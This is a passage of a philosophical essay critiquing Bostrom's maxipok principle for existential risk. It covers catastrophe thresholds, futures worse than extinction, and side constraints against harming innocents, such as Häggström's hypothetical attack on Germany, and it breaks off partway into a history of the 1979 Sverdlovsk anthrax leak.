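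### Why moving the threshold doesn't work

Let *f* be the smallest share of the future's value whose permanent loss counts as drastic. Bostrom gives no figure. Greaves, discussing a closely related definition, suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose *f* is 50%. One option permanently loses 49% of the future's value but removes all risk of extinction. The other loses nothing but leaves a 1% risk of extinction. Maxipok favours the first because it guarantees an OK outcome, although its expected value is 0.51 and the other's is 0.99. If *f* were 90%, maxipok would favour even a certain loss of 89% to remove the same risk.

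Examples like this exist for every threshold *f* above zero. Take any extinction risk *r* smaller than *f*, and any loss *d* between *r* and *f*. An option that removes the risk but loses *d* has a 100% chance of an OK outcome, while an option that keeps the risk and loses nothing has a chance of 1 − *r*. Maxipok therefore favours the first option, even though its expected value is 1 − *d*, which is lower than the second option's 1 − *r*. Strong World Government is an example with *r* at 1% and *d* at 5%.

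A lower threshold makes these mistakes smaller but allows a different one. Suppose *f* is 5%, so that the world government counts as a catastrophe. A future certain to be worth 94% of the best possible one would then count as a catastrophe too. Someone following maxipok would have to give up that future for a 2% chance of the best one and a 98% chance of extinction, reducing expected value from 0.94 to 0.02.

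| Smallest loss that counts as drastic | Most value maxipok could give up to remove a tiny risk | Most value it could give up to avoid a certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 90% | Almost 10% |
| 50% | Almost 50% | Almost 50% |
| 5% | Almost 5% | Almost 95% |
| 1% | Almost 1% | Almost 99% |

With a threshold of zero, maxipok would tell people to maximize the chance of a perfect future, however small that chance was.

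The table shows the worst possible mistakes, but a defender of maxipok can fairly ask how often decisions come close to them. Perhaps most lock-ins with predictable effects on the far future would leave less than a tenth of its value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. This claim is weaker than Dichotomy because it allows some exceptions.

For example, suppose that 90% of possible lock-ins would destroy 95% of the future's value and the other 10% would destroy 40%. Consider a policy that removes a 1% extinction risk but might cause one of these lock-ins. If only the worse kind counts as a catastrophe, maxipok permits the policy when the chance of lock-in is below 1.11%. The expected-value limit is 1.12%, so maxipok is almost exactly right. If the two kinds of lock-in were equally likely, maxipok would permit a chance of up to 2%, which is somewhat too permissive because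 the expected-value limit would be about 1.5%.

These figures concern a typical risky policy, so they don't help when people know that a particular proposal would cause a moderate loss, as the governments in Strong World Government do.

### Catastrophe as lost expected value

Another difficulty with Bostrom's definition is the word "permanent." Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This should count as an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as any other. But if humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the trouble is that the definition treats potential as something we either have or lack, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss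 of a large fraction of expected value.

On this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe even if humanity eventually escapes. If the rulers later made escape impossible, that would be a second catastrophe. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe," an event that greatly increases expected value.

Greaves reaches a similar view by asking what "potential" means, and concludes that the most useful meaning is expected value. It can't mean the value of the best future that remains possible, because a regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves that future possible. It also shouldn't mean the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as it could, since part of what makes a permanent dictatorship terrible is that humanity won't act well. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured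 relative to immediate and painless extinction.

Measuring the loss in expected value helps classify surveillance that might be reversed. Suppose life under the Panopticon is worth nothing and there is a 20% chance that people will eventually remove the tags and recover the future's full value. Introducing the system then destroys 80% of the future's expected value, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. If life under the tags is worth 60% of the best future, the loss is at most 40%, which is below both thresholds.

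The answer also depends on whose estimate of the chance we use. Greaves describes a dictatorship whose inner circle knows that its technology has made it permanent, while everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. She prefers probabilities based on the evidence of whoever is judging, so the inner circle and the citizens could disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred without either being mistaken. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. These would settle the matter, but people deciding whether to wear the tags could not find out what they were.

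Neither version removes the counterexamples, because each still requires a "large" fraction to be lost. To avoid them, we would have to count every loss in proportion to its size, so that a 5% loss was a twentieth of a catastrophe. Strong World Government would then add 0.05 of a catastrophe and remove 0.01, and the rule would reject it. But the expected amount of catastrophe would then be the share of the future's value that we expect to lose, so minimizing it would be the same as maximizing expected value.

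If defenders of maxipok keep a threshold, the rule will recommend the worse option in some cases. If they drop it, the rule gives the right answers, but only by requiring the full calculation that a rule of thumb was supposed to spare people. They would have to estimate how good the future would be under every policy, which is much harder than asking whether a policy makes extinction less likely. Bostrom has joked that a philosopher who keeps weakening a principle to make it more probably correct eventually arrives at something like "do what is best," having achieved "perfect sterility."

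He has a point, but it supports maxipok only as an approximation. Changing the definition of existential catastrophe can bring the rule closer to maximizing expected value, but can't make it both exact and simple.

### Futures worse than extinction

Caplan suggests that eternal totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. This is a further problem for maxipok, which counts both simply as failures. In a note, Bostrom mentions that some states of being may be much worse than death and that his chart of risks could include a category of "hellish severity," but he does not explore this category.

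Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and a permanent tyranny is worth −*h*. In the earlier example of an engineered pandemic, the Panopticon raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 94% to 97.8%, while adding a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. The expected value is 0.94 without the system and 0.978 − 0.01*h* with it. If *h* is above 3.8, meaning that the tyranny would be more than 3.8 times as bad as a good future would be good, the Panopticon is the worse choice, but maxipok would still favour it.

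It is hard to say whether a tyranny could be that bad. Most historical tyrannies left people with lives they wanted to go on living, so an *h* near zero seems more plausible for a merely oppressive regime. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no limit to how bad the future could be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the solar system's resources support an enormous number of beings who live long lives full of excruciating suffering. A new technology might painlessly end this world before the suffering begins, but if it failed, there would be ten times as many victims. They find it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If so, people should use the technology only if its chance of success is above 90%. Maxipok gives no guidance here, because neither option has any chance of an OK outcome.

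Defenders of maxipok could fix this by giving hellish futures extra weight, so that an outcome worth −4 counted as five extinctions. Bostrom has said that reducing the probability of negative-value outcomes is obviously important, so he would presumably accept something like this. But choosing the weights is another step towards a full calculation of expected value.

A permanence requirement can also exclude something terrible. Greaves describes a sadist who creates more people this century than we expect to live after 2200, and tortures all of them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, yet it isn't permanent. Greaves recognizes that the case is unrealistic and thinks excluding it may be sensible, because the dangers people worry about would last. That is reasonable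 if the purpose of the definition is to direct attention to real threats. But a decision rule built on the same definition would require us to accept the torture to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

### Who decides what counts as a dystopia

We can often recognize a dystopia without settling difficult ethical questions. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. He expects general agreement that this would be a catastrophe if it were irreversible. But he acknowledges that people will disagree about futures in which human nature changes fundamentally. He thinks ruling out such changes forever might be a catastrophe, while a critic of human enhancement might think the changes themselves would be one. Bostrom and such a critic could both follow maxipok and work against each other.

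A desired dystopia is harder to identify because its inhabitants wouldn't complain. If people gradually replaced themselves with machines they wrongly believed were conscious, everyone might approve until the last person was gone.

Very good futures can also fail Bostrom's test. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living on Earth or beyond, with little suffering, great freedom and no war. By their common-sense intuitions, no better future would justify trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But they estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If value adds up across lives, as Bostrom assumes for simplicity, a civilization that always remained this small would realize only a tiny part of the possible value. Its future would then be dismally flawed, and maxipok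 would favour the gamble. Ord's description of a terrible form of civilization "with little or no value" doesn't fit this utopia.

*Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how to study catastrophe under moral uncertainty, objects that abstract and ambiguous definitions in the field often hide moral assumptions. These assumptions can affect which risks researchers prioritize and what policies they recommend. The chapter suggests using deliberative democratic processes and a wider range of approaches, and studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethical question of whether humanity should continue.

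This criticism seems fair, especially of using one phrase for both extinction and permanent stagnation. Almost everyone has reason to prevent a disaster that kills everyone alive, but the case for treating a contented, stagnant world as equally bad depends heavily on the value of creating very large numbers of future people. Researchers could report the two risks separately and let others decide how to weigh them. Greaves doubts that a purely factual definition would make these disagreements easier to discuss. People might agree about which events met the definition but would then disagree about how bad those events were.

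Bostrom thinks a majority of the world's population would probably come to support reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. A majority may support that general aim without supporting any particular definition of existential risk. A vote is also an unreliable way to detect a dystopia that the majority wants. A vote would be more useful before a lock-in, while dissenters can still argue their case and nobody has altered people's motives.

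Bostrom's other answer is to include moral uncertainty in the estimate of risk. On his account, even an outcome we can predict can be an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, whether or not it would in fact be fine. Few people could be 99% sure that a less diverse and more authoritarian world would not turn out to be dismal. If a delegate thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it would, Strong World Government adds more existential risk than it removes, and maxipok implies rejecting it.

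This is probably the best defence of maxipok against that case, but an opponent can use it too. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that free, divided societies will drift into something dismal could count that as a reason to form the government. Bostrom illustrates his approach with a loss of biodiversity, which we are sure isn't good, though we aren't sure it is bad. The contested cases are harder because some people sincerely think a single world order would be better than what we have, so the answer depends on how much weight each view deserves. The definition of catastrophe doesn't determine those weights.

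### Using the rule more modestly

Defenders could instead accept the counterexamples and keep maxipok as a rough guide. This works best for small decisions. A donor who pays for better detection of new pathogens might lower the risk of extinction very slightly and probably won't change how free or diverse the future is, so the donor can compare projects by how much risk they remove. A government deciding whether to join a world state also has to consider freedom and diversity, so maxipok is least reliable for the decisions that affect the future most.

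A simple rule can also help people cooperate, but this is mainly an advantage of the survival-only rule. Rival governments might agree to avoid destroying the world even if they could never agree on what a good world would be like. Once the definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopia, the United States and China would have to agree on which political systems count as dystopian.

Defenders could also point out that Bostrom restricts the rule to impersonal action. This is a reasonable response to objections about people alive today, such as those who would die during a long delay to superintelligence, and it leaves room for rights. It doesn't help with Strong World Government. The 5% loss there falls on the future people whose existence is the reason for caring so much about extinction, so an impersonal altruist should reject that government too.

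### Keeping options open

A more substantial revision would change the goal. Bostrom wants humanity to keep its ability to recognize value, and thinks we should try to reach a position from which a wiser humanity could choose well. We would need much greater knowledge, better judgement, a greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and far more technology and resources. Our values would also have to remain uncorrupted, and ideally improve. He offers this as another way of looking at existential risk, but it could serve as a separate test that a policy has to pass as well as maxipok.

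On this test, locking in mediocre values looks bad even if the resulting future isn't dismal, because nobody could improve it. The test also distinguishes between two world governments that maxipok treats as equal, one that citizens could reform and one that they couldn't. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each government makes life 5% worse while it lasts, but citizens have a 1% chance per century of reforming the first. The first would last a hundred centuries on average and reduce the future's value by about half a millionth. The second would reduce it by 5%.

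A pause of ten million years passes the test, provided that humanity can end it. The test also protects both good and bad options. A society that can change its values can abandon good ones, and it may leave open the possibility of a charismatic dictator. Preventing these outcomes would mean locking something in, perhaps a constitution that forbids any other lock-in.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest a related principle, to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." This would direct attention to the terms of a world government as well as to the risk it removes. But the principle doesn't include a way to choose between a lock-in and a risk of extinction. If the bioterrorism risk were 30% and only an irreversible government could remove it, forming the government would be right despite the 5% loss, since the expected value would be 0.95 instead of 0.70. Extinction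 leaves no options, so anyone who wants to keep options open has to care about safety as well.

We therefore need to decide how much extra extinction risk is worth accepting to have a government that people can later reform. If the alternative is a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value, the answer is almost five percentage points, whereas maxipok rules out even a hundredth of a point.

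## Harming innocent people to reduce extinction risk

Governments could sometimes make extinction less likely by killing or imprisoning innocent people. Someone who follows maxipok strictly would object only if this raises the overall probability of existential catastrophe. Bostrom says there are other moral ends, so he needn't accept everything the rule favours. But he doesn't say which ends should override the rule or how much extra risk we should accept for their sake.

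### The lunatic in Germany

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The evidence is credible, but the lunatic has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström fears that a president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?*, a forum discussion of a paper by the philosopher Torres, quotes the passage.

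On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. Germany has about 83 million people, so the attack seems to save about 120 lives for each person it kills. It would still save more lives in expectation than it took if the lunatic's chance of success were one in a hundred million.

The result is very different if we count only people alive today. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion of them is an expected loss of 8,300 lives, a ten-thousandth of the number who would die in the attack.

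Maxipok compares only the probability of an OK outcome with and without the attack, so the 83 million deaths carry no weight in themselves. If the attack had no other effect on existential risk, the rule would favour it even if the lunatic's chance of success were one in a trillion. On the cautious estimate, the attack would then kill thousands of people for every life it saved in expectation.

### Whether maxipok recommends the attack

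Häggström himself replies that destroying Germany would damage international stability and increase the existential risk from nuclear war by more than one in a million. This is very likely true. Suppose the attack had a 10% chance of starting a general nuclear war, and such a war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The attack would then add a risk of one in ten thousand, a hundred times the risk it removed. Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to end the human species, but even a small chance is enough for Häggström's reply to hold. With a 10% chance of war, the attack would reduce existential risk only if such a war had less than a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

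The president also learns very little from the CIA's report. If one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, Germany already has about 83 people who would destroy civilization if they could. If each had a one-in-83-million chance of succeeding, their combined risk would be one in a million even without the report. The same reasoning would apply to every country of similar size, and a president who acted on it would have to attack them all.

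So maxipok almost certainly rejects the attack as Häggström describes it. The example is still troubling because maxipok rejects the attack for the wrong reason. Most people think that killing 83 million innocent people is wrong because of what it does to them, whatever its effect on international stability. Häggström also asks whether we can trust world leaders to understand the indirect effects. A leader who did the simple calculation but overlooked those effects would reach the horrifying conclusion that the attack was justified.

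The example can also easily be changed so that the reply fails. If the lunatic's chance were 1%, then on the figures above the attack would remove a hundred times as much risk as it added, and maxipok would favour it. Or suppose he was on an isolated island with 100,000 inhabitants, and the president could destroy it in a way that everyone would mistake for a volcanic eruption. There would be no retaliation, so maxipok would favour the attack even if his chance were one in a million.

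One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that such cases don't require Bostrom's huge numbers, since people have defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, torture and civilian casualties in war on the grounds that they save more lives than they take. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"* (Belfield, 2021) similarly calls the German example a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism. This is correct, but Bostrom's numbers make the objection much more serious. If only people alive today count, destroying Germany would save lives on average when the lunatic's chance of success is above 1%. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that threshold is over a million times lower.

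### Distrusting small probabilities

Another response is to distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile series of posts about Häggström's book, compares Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. The series says the same reasoning could justify blowing up a statue in case it turned into a demon that destroyed humanity. Häggström denies the similarity, partly because an unknown probability isn't necessarily low. Debunking Denialism answers that Pascal also treated the probability as unknown.

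Häggström has since become more cautious about this arithmetic. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he repeats the calculation for a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model kills everyone, and again gets 10 billion expected deaths. He gives such results serious weight but doesn't treat them as enough to prohibit an action. He also now considers longtermism an impractical detour when arguing for action against AI, because the fact that AI could kill everyone alive by 2030 is reason enough to worry.

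Greaves and MacAskill discuss the general problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, they reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the problem to arise. Belfield likewise says that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny changes in risk. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and thinks good policies might reduce the risk by 1 to 10%.

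These replies help longtermists who want to fund research or arms control, but they make the problem of harming innocent people worse. If a single policy could reduce existential risk by several percentage points, a president couldn't dismiss the case for a terrible act on the grounds that the probability involved was suspiciously small, and would need some other reason to rule the act out.

### Side constraints

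Häggström rules out the attack by insisting that there are "things that you simply cannot do," however much future value is at stake. Robert Nozick gave the standard account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called them side constraints. They restrict what we may do while pursuing our goals, rather than adding to the outcomes we should bring about.

Someone whose goal is to minimize murders will commit one murder to prevent five others, but someone who accepts a constraint against murder won't, even though more people will be murdered as a result. Nozick defends such constraints on the grounds that people are separate. We may choose a painful operation for the sake of our later health, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. When we kill one person for the benefit of others, the victim doesn't gain on balance.

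A large enough benefit could outweigh a very large harm, but not a constraint like this. Replacing 10¹⁶ future lives with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ years of computer-based life therefore makes no difference. It would be hard for the president to claim that he intends to kill only the lunatic and that the other deaths are side effects, because his plan is to kill each person in Germany in case that person is the lunatic.

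However, absolute constraints are hard to defend when catastrophe is certain. Suppose the lunatic is certain to succeed unless the president destroys Germany. Every German will die whatever the president does, and the attack would save 8.2 billion other people without shortening anyone's life by much. It is hard to see for whose sake he should refuse. Nozick himself left open whether constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror."

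### Threshold deontology

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, but they often accept that such acts become permissible when enough is at stake. This view is called threshold deontology. A simple version forbids killing an innocent person unless doing so saves at least a certain number of others.

Astronomical numbers of future people make this idea much harder to defend. The table shows how high the lunatic's chance of success would have to be for such a threshold to allow the attack on Germany, ignoring any risk the attack itself adds. The last column uses 10³² future lives, which is Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of human life in space divided into lives of 100 years.

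| Lives saved per person killed | Counting 8.3 billion people alive today | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Counting 10³² future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 120 million | About 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 12 million | About 1 in 10²³ |
| 1,000 | Never | 1 in 120,000 | About 1 in 10²¹ |
| 1 million | Never | 1 in 120 | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | Never | Never | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |

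A threshold of a million lives per victim would almost never permit killing an innocent person in an ordinary emergency, but if future lives count fully, it would permit it in almost any case that involves extinction risk. On the cautious estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives, which would justify killing a hundred people. Almost any decision about a dangerous technology might change the risk by that much.

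A threshold deontologist could raise the threshold enormously, but a larger estimate of the size of the future might still exceed it. It seems better to require that the catastrophe be likely as well as large. The president would need good evidence that the lunatic would probably succeed and that nothing less destructive would stop him. Most people think about killing in self-defence in a similar way, since they don't think a remote possibility of attack is enough to justify it. This requirement also prevents uncertainty about the size of the future from weakening the constraint.

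Critics, including Larry Alexander in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), object that any threshold is arbitrary. If we may kill an innocent person to save a thousand people but not to save 999, it's hard to explain why one more life makes the difference. The rule can also have perverse results. Suppose a terrorist holds 999 hostages, and the only way to free them is to kill an innocent child. If one more person is taken hostage, killing the child becomes permissible, so the original hostages should be glad that another person is in danger.

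Part of the answer is that the boundary can be vague. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a single grain isn't one and a truckload is. Similarly, we can be confident that a one-in-a-million chance doesn't justify killing 83 million people, even if we don't know exactly what chance would. A more gradual view, on which the reasons against killing become easier to outweigh as the stakes rise, would avoid the sudden jump. But astronomical numbers could then outweigh those reasons again, unless we limit how much they count.

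Defenders of maxipok can't easily object that a line for constraints is arbitrary, because their own rule needs a line between futures that are merely worse and futures that count as existential catastrophes. The line for constraints at least determines whether others may kill someone, which matters to the people on either side of it.

### Imprisoning people who might attack

Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis contains a less fanciful case. He says that if a technology made it easy to destroy a city, and the authorities lacked a fully universal monitoring system, they might try locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1% chance of attempting such an attack or worse. He presents this as an extreme measure that states could attempt, without recommending it. He also predicts that a frightened public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent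 people for every genuine plotter.

If the indicators gave accurate probabilities, there would be 99 innocent people for every plotter among those just above the 1% line. The ratio among all detainees would be lower, because some would be well above the line. But if the indicators overstated the probabilities tenfold, there would be 999 innocent people for every plotter at the line. At a ratio of a hundred to one, catching all 8,000 members of a worldwide apocalyptic residual would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

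Unlike the attack on Germany, this policy might appeal even to someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose each plotter would have a 10% chance of destroying a city of a million people. Imprisoning one plotter along with a hundred innocent people would then save about 100,000 lives in expectation, or 1,000 for each innocent prisoner.

As with the Panopticon, a strict follower of maxipok has little reason to support the detentions if they could at most prevent the loss of some cities. If the attacks might permanently end civilization, the same person supports the detentions without giving any weight to the prisoners, except through the risk that a government with such powers becomes a permanent tyranny. Maxipok therefore seems to give too little weight to both the cities and the prisoners.

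Belfield thinks existential risks have come mostly from state militaries and large companies, and will continue to. If he is right, imprisoning suspicious individuals would do a lot of harm for little benefit. Bostrom's scenario assumes a technology that changes where the danger comes from, so Belfield's point is a good objection to adopting the policy now, but it doesn't apply to the scenario itself.

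### How the harms differ

Constraints don't apply equally to everything a government might do for the sake of safety.

| What the government does | Example | What makes it easier or harder to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Kills bystanders | Destroying Germany | The victims lose everything and nobody can compensate them |
| Restrains possible attackers | Imprisoning people with a 1% chance of attempting an attack | Prisoners lose years of freedom, but can appeal and receive compensation |
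| Imposes small risks | Vaccinating everyone with a vaccine that occasionally kills | Each person may be safer overall |
| Limits liberty by law | Licensing DNA synthesis or capping computing power | The limits apply to everyone, and voters can change them |

Quarantine is probably the closest familiar parallel to preventive imprisonment, since it confines blameless people because they might endanger others. But quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, and a test can show that someone isn't infectious. No test can show that someone will never attack a city, so preventive imprisonment might last as long as the dangerous technology does. Keeping suspects away from laboratories and dangerous materials would restrict the 99 innocent people much less and might be nearly as effective. If it were, even someone who accepted a fairly low threshold for harming innocent people should reject imprisonment.

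An absolute constraint against harming innocent people can't also forbid every small risk of harming them, because then we could do nothing. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance, perhaps more than 10⁻³⁰, of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

A better test is whether the people at risk have reason to accept it. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring and would kill one person in ten, so each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from it. A vaccine gives full protection but kills one recipient in a million. Vaccinating 8.3 billion people would kill about 8,300 innocent recipients, but each person would have good reason to take the vaccine because it would make their risk of death a thousand times lower. In Häggström's example, the attack reduces each German's chance of survival from 999,999 in a million to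 zero. The Germans and the vaccine recipients both face harm for the sake of general safety, but only the recipients could reasonably agree to it beforehand.

Small risks also add up. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter," the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A constraint on imposing risk therefore has to apply to the total risk from a series of acts as well as to each act.

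Ordinary laws raise the fewest difficulties. Requiring a licence for DNA synthesis inconveniences researchers, but it sacrifices nobody, and the lawmakers are subject to it too. The Panopticon is harder to classify. Constraints against killing and imprisonment don't cover it, and it would apply to everyone equally, but it would take away nearly all privacy. Someone who thinks that people have a right to privacy could object that its tags violate a constraint, but anyone who denies that right could object only to the tags' effects.

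### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish claims about which options are best from claims about what we ought to do. They argue that the options with the best effects on the very long run are usually the best overall. To get from this to a claim about duty, they need a principle that non-consequentialists can accept. The one they use, quoted in the forum post *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, holds that we ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint applies, and the personal prerogatives involved are minor. A prerogative is a permission to give extra weight to our own interests or projects.

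The abstract of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", as reproduced in *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, says that the claim about duty plausibly follows "even by non-consequentialist lights." This is reasonable for a donor choosing between charities, because neither choice violates anyone's rights. The principle does not support the attack on Germany, where a very serious constraint applies.

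*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest, since moderate deontologists already let high stakes override even the most serious constraints. But as the table of thresholds shows, this permission is modest only while very high stakes are rare. If most decisions that affect extinction risk count as emergencies, a moderate deontologist will agree with a consequentialist about nearly all of them.

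In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen attributes a stronger claim to Greaves and MacAskill, that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high, and argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it. He also appeals to the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. If we adopt a policy that makes life worse in 500 years, most of the people living then would never have existed under the better policy, so it's hard for them to complain that we wronged them. Our reason to choose the better policy is then that it would make the world better, and a duty owed to particular people today may take priority over that reason.

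Prerogatives also limit what people must do for the future. Bergström (2016), reviewing *Here Be Dragons*, notes that Häggström seems to think we should spend almost all our resources on preventing extinction. Bergström resists that conclusion, suggesting that it could ask too much of people alive now. So a person might accept that extinction would be by far the worst outcome and still deny that everyone must give up nearly everything to prevent it.

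### Adding up small claims

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's claims. Many of us think we should save one person's life rather than spare other people a mild headache, however many of them there are. On a non-aggregative view, we compare only the strongest claim on each side. On a partially aggregative view, we add claims together only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest opposing claim.

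Emma Curran applied this idea to longtermism in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). She argues that each future person has only a very weak claim to our help in preventing catastrophe, because each has such a small chance of benefiting. In the German example, a person in Berlin faces certain death if the president attacks, while each person elsewhere, present or future, faces at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing their life if he doesn't. The Berliner's claim is therefore at least a million times stronger than any claim against it. If weak claims don't add up, it makes no difference whether there are 10¹⁰ of them or 10⁵².

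This explains why the attack is wrong without appealing to a threshold, but it has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a donor can either save one child who will otherwise die or reduce everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic by one in a million. The second option saves about 8,300 lives in expectation, but no single person has a claim nearly as strong as the child's. On a strict non-aggregative view that compares people's chances in this way, the donor should save the child. Governments that reasoned like this would struggle to justify most public health measures.

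In a working paper on this conflict, Heikkinen traces it to the principle that Greaves and MacAskill use to derive duties from high stakes. He thinks supporters of strong longtermism would do better to argue against non-aggregative and partially aggregative views than to try to accommodate them. The pandemic example gives them a good argument, although it is weaker against partially aggregative views, which could add up risks when the opposing claim is also a small risk.

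### The constraint against doing harm

In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill describe a difficulty that looking far ahead also creates for people who accept constraints. Someone who drives to the shops slightly delays other drivers, which eventually changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children are born. Those children and their descendants will affect millions of others, so the trip will cause many deaths and prevent many others. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the deaths prevented don't make up for the deaths caused, and it seems safest to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest that the most promising way out is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

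Charlotte Unruh has examined how someone could keep the constraint against doing harm without this result. One natural way is to limit the constraint to harms that people can foresee and trace to their own conduct. The driver can't know who will die because of the trip, or whether staying at home would lead to fewer deaths, whereas the president knows what will happen to the people of Germany. The paralysis argument is therefore a serious problem for a constraint that covers every remote consequence, but a much smaller one for the narrower constraint that the German example relies on.

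### A constrained maxipok

One rule that combines the two ideas is to choose the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome among those that violate no serious constraint. A constraint may be violated only when an existential catastrophe is likely otherwise, the violation would probably prevent it, and no less harmful option would do nearly as well. Bostrom could accept such a rule, since he allows for other moral ends. The rule forbids the attack on Germany and, unless the danger is extreme, the mass detention of people who each have a 1% chance of planning an attack.

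In Häggström's original case, refusing to attack adds a one in a million risk of extinction. At the annual risk of 0.1% that the Stern Review assumed, humanity runs that much risk about every nine hours. Even if presidents refused a thousand such attacks, the total added risk would be about 0.1%. Refusing to commit atrocities for tiny reductions in risk therefore adds little risk overall, unless the opportunities are extremely common.

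The constraint leads to many expected deaths when the risk is large but not quite large enough to override it. If "likely" means more than 50%, the president must not attack when the lunatic has a 40% chance of destroying humanity. His refusal would lead to 3.3 billion expected deaths among existing people, about 40 times as many as the attack would cause. Lowering the required probability to 10% would greatly reduce the expected deaths from the worst refusal, but it would also permit a president to kill 83 million people to prevent something that would probably never have happened. Reasonable people could disagree about which threshold is worse, and estimates of the size of the future do little to settle the question.

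Constraints also don't solve maxipok's other problems. A world government that every nation joined after a free and fair vote might not violate anyone's rights. The constrained rule would still favour it in the Strong World Government case, giving up 5% of the future's value to remove a 1% risk.

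## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the case for open societies

Nearly every case so far depends on the idea that governments can make people safer by controlling them more. If control often makes disasters more likely, maxipok gives less support to a world government or universal surveillance, and freedom and safety conflict less than they seem to. The 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk is a useful test, because few governments have watched their citizens more closely than the Soviet Union did.

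### The leak and the cover story

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the anthrax had spread through the air from a military microbiology facility. They worked out where the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. More than 90% of those they could place had been in a narrow strip running south from the facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, and the wind blew that way on 2 April, two days before the first recorded case.

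Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths. They began with 68 names from a list the Russian government had used to compensate families, removed three people whose tissue samples didn't support the diagnosis, and added an unidentified man. The true number may be higher. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, witnesses claimed about 105 deaths, one article gave as many as a thousand, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Meselson and colleagues thought the official list might be nearly complete, so 66 is probably a good minimum.

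The cover story may have cost lives. Doctors identified the disease on 11 April. Of the 62 deaths with a recorded date, 41 came after that, and at least 27 of those people hadn't yet fallen ill when the disease was identified. Officials spent the following weeks warning people about uninspected meat, disinfecting kitchens and shooting stray dogs. They gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, although anthrax doesn't pass from person to person. The people in most danger were those who had breathed the same air as the patients, including workmates at a nearby ceramics factory. Officials did offer vaccines in the affected district from mid-April, but doctors didn't know where the wind had carried the spores. If the military had told them, they could have treated the people most at risk first.

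### Thirteen years of denial

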